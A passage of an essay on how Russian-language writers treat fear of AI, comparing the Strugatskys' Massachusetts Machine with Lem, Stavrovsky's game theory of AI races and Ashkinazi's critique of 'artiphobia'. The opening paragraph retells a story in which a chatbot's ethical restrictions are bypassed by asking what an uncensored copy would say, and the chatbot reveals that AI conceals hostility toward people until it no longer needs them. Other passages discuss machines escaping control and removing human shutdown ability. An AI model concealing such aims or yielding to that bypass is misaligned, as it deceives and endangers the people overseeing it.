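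Russian-language writers also describe an AI that hides its hostility. In a 2021 story by R. Ibatullin, a man gets round a chatbot's ethical restrictions by asking what an uncensored copy of it would answer. The chatbot, Athena, explains that programs like itself don't want to destroy most people at present, because the programs couldn't survive without people. They expect to have an economy that hardly needs human labour by about 2100. A machine like Athena would not have alarmed anybody in its first four minutes, so the Strugatskys' story is a poor warning against this kind of danger.

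None of these articles quotes Gorbovsky. They don't always get even famous characters right. Sergeev and Sergeeva, for example, call Clarke's computer HAL-8000 instead of HAL 9000.

Four of the five articles mention Lem, perhaps partly because he explains more than the Strugatskys do. In his story "Ananke", a ship's computer has picked up the psychological defects of the man who trained it, which gives readers a cause they can apply to real machines or dispute. Lem's GOLEM XIV lectures people at length, while Gorbovsky describes the Massachusetts machine's behaviour to his listeners with a single verb.

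Lem's GOLEM XIV could also mislead anyone searching for the Strugatskys' machine. According to Bereś's *Potwór z Massachusetts* (2015), American journalists in the fiction nickname it the "monster of Massachusetts". The Pentagon commissioned it as the supreme electronic commander of American forces in a total war. It proved useless for the job and eventually vanished, leaving only reports of a glow over the institute that housed it. It has almost nothing in common with the Strugatskys' machine except the state, and no example of anyone confusing the two has turned up. Still, a writer working from memory could mix up "monster of Massachusetts" and "Massachusetts nightmare". A blend of the two is one conceivable origin for the untraced phrase, though the only evidence for this is the resemblance.

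Russian writers may leave the machine out simply because their readers wouldn't recognise it. Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina (2025), who work at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, complain that in a lecture hall of about a hundred students, nobody had read any science fiction, including Lem's *Solaris*, or seen Andrei Tarkovsky's film of it. This is one anecdote from people worried about the decline of culture, but if students don't know *Solaris*, they are unlikely to know a page from the fourth chapter of *Far Rainbow*.

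### Machines that outrun the people in charge

An earlier article by two of the same writers comes closest to the Strugatskys. In *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Problem of Culture"), Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) head a section with a line by the brothers, "Do we need ourselves?" They evidently know the Strugatskys and are worried about fast machines, yet they again take their example of one from Lem, this time from a mock essay on the weapons of the 21st century. Lem imagines weapons that decide faster and faster whether and how to attack, until their speed brings chance back into war, and he concludes that incredibly fast systems make mistakes incredibly fast.

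Akhromeeva and colleagues apply this to nuclear deterrence. They note that since the Cuban missile crisis, leaders have relied on a direct line that lets two people talk quickly. They quote an expert, S. Karelov, who expects AI systems to take over such exchanges and ask each other two billion clarifying questions in the time available. Akhromeeva and colleagues think handing over such decisions would be the end, because once a computer error can decide the fate of the world, one eventually will.

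The Massachusetts Machine would have been a natural illustration of speed, but it would have misled readers about the rest of the problem. Its makers had no enemy, so they could cut the power and lose only an experiment, whereas a country that switches off its military AI may leave itself open to another country's. Malinetsky and colleagues write that a squadron moves at the speed of its slowest ship, and that in many weapons systems the slowest ship is now the human being. They imagine a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands of tiny robots that only other machines could fight. An army that accepts this reasoning will want to remove the person who can switch the machine off, however frightening the machine is.

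Both articles express more concern about what computers do to people than about a machine that escapes control. Akhromeeva and colleagues report that, in a conversation, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark feared a machine uprising less than the damage that primitive AI could do in a conflict between nuclear powers. Malinetsky and colleagues open a section with a saying attributed to S. J. Harris, that the real danger is people starting to think like computers. Gorbovsky's objection to "machine logic" would illustrate these concerns better than his story about the machine.

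### Can anyone hold back a dangerous invention?

Gorbovsky worries that the Council will lift its ban. Russian-language writers disagree about whether such bans can work, but they base their arguments on weapons and game theory rather than the novel.

Akhromeeva and colleagues are hopeful. They point out that in the 20th century the leading powers managed to ban chemical and biological weapons and limit their nuclear arsenals, and they think a similar effort is needed for AI. They want people to decide which tools to make and which to renounce.

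The Minsk-based philosopher Igor Stavrovsky thinks renouncing a tool is usually futile. In *Равновесие Винера и технический прогресс* ("Wiener Equilibrium and Technological Progress"), Stavrovsky (2021) starts from Norbert Wiener's remark that if scientists like him gave up cybernetics, the work would only pass to the most irresponsible and greedy engineers. Stavrovsky turns this into a game in which two inventors separately discover how to build a military AI that would guarantee victory in any war. Both see that it might endanger even its owner. They can agree to stop, but neither can be sure the other will keep the agreement, so both carry on. Stavrovsky concludes that if a technology is feasible and valuable, and somebody knows how to make it, people should assume it will be made and prepare for the consequences.

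He supports this with the examples of the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested four years after the United States, and gene editing. A team at the University of Pennsylvania needed about two years to get regulators' approval for an experiment on people, while approval in China sometimes took a day.

The argument is weaker than it looks because its result depends on the values of the outcomes, which Stavrovsky doesn't give. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to an inventor, losing is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −100 to each of them, and that the risk of disaster is the same whether one or both build the machine. If they put that risk at 5%, it lowers their expected payoff by 5. Building alone is then worth 5, which is better than holding back, and an inventor whose rival is building does better by competing, so both build, as Stavrovsky expects.

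At a risk of 20%, the expected loss from disaster is 20. Building alone is now worth minus 10, and holding back is worth 0 if the rival also holds back. An inventor who trusts the rival has good reason to stop. An agreement can now hold, although both will still build if they distrust each other.

A story like Gorbovsky's could help here. If a creator has seen the machine run and says it was terrifying, other inventors have a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, even if he can't explain why. This only helps if they believe him, and Banin wouldn't believe him.

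Stavrovsky thinks the game changes little if there is only one inventor, which is roughly the Council's situation. That seems wrong when the risk is high, because an inventor who has no rival and expects to lose 10 by building can choose not to build.

Malinetsky and colleagues tell a story from their own institute that supports Stavrovsky better than his own examples do. The world chess champion Mikhail Botvinnik once came to propose a program that could play chess. One of the three objected categorically that chess should be left to people, but many colleagues found the problem interesting and went ahead. Akhromeeva and colleagues recount that American graduate students achieved the decisive success, and a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the objection had prevailed in Moscow, computers would have overtaken people at chess anyway. But nobody thought a chess program might kill them,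 so the case is little evidence of what people do when they are really afraid.

### Is the fear an old superstition?

Alpa's remark that every age has its own sorcerers and ghosts has a modern counterpart in an essay by Leonid Ashkinazi, a physics teacher and an editor of the popular science magazine *Химия и жизнь* ("Chemistry and Life"). The essay, *Искусственный – это естественно, или Против артифобии* ("Artificial Is Natural, or Against Artiphobia"), appeared in the proceedings of a conference on Lem. Ashkinazi (2025) takes the word "artiphobia", meaning fear of AI, from the essayist Mikhail Epstein, who considers this fear a form of xenophobia. Ashkinazi doesn't mention the machine either, though he lists among his own writings the notes for a lecture meant for a game based on the Strugatskys' books.

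Ashkinazi thinks people want a mighty power that will do everything for them and also obey without question. They sense that the two are hardly compatible, and this frightens them. They then attribute to AI the vile behavior they see in people, although AI doesn't share the history that made people that way. Ashkinazi also thinks the press profits from the fear and embellishes it with terms like "singularity" and "enormous speed".

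One of Ashkinazi's opponents imagined a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes its owner to the police because the address he gave is near an opposition rally. Ashkinazi replies that the car could save petrol by locking the owner in and staying where it is. He thinks clever people base such nightmares on what they know about human beings.

He would probably see Gorbovsky's very fast machine as an early example, but his diagnosis fits the Terminator better. Gorbovsky doesn't accuse the machine of tyranny, murder or any other human crime, so it is hard to say what anyone has projected onto it.

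Sergeev and Sergeeva observe that fear of AI isn't confined to uneducated people scared by films. They point to the open letter of March 2023, in which more than a thousand experts called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Ashkinazi writes that this sort of evidence proves nothing, because in any field where people argue by citing authorities, someone can find an authority for the opposite view. That is a fair objection to counting signatures, but it has less force against the creator in Gorbovsky's story, who was speaking of something he had apparently seen.

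Ashkinazi does allow for one real danger. People and programs share computer time, so a program busy with its own affairs might stop serving people. This would be a good, if undramatic, reading of "it began to behave", though it doesn't explain the terror. He expects programs' ability to resist people to grow smoothly, as it does in children, which would give people time to adapt. But he admits that machine intelligence might at some point begin to develop quickly. In that case, he hopes machines would set up a reserve for people, as people do for other species, and he would like it to have internet access.

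His reassurance therefore depends mostly on the pace of change. The machine in Gorbovsky's story doesn't develop gradually, and people could barely switch it off on its first run. Ashkinazi answers that case only with a joke, although the story is fiction and can't show that real machines will change so abruptly.
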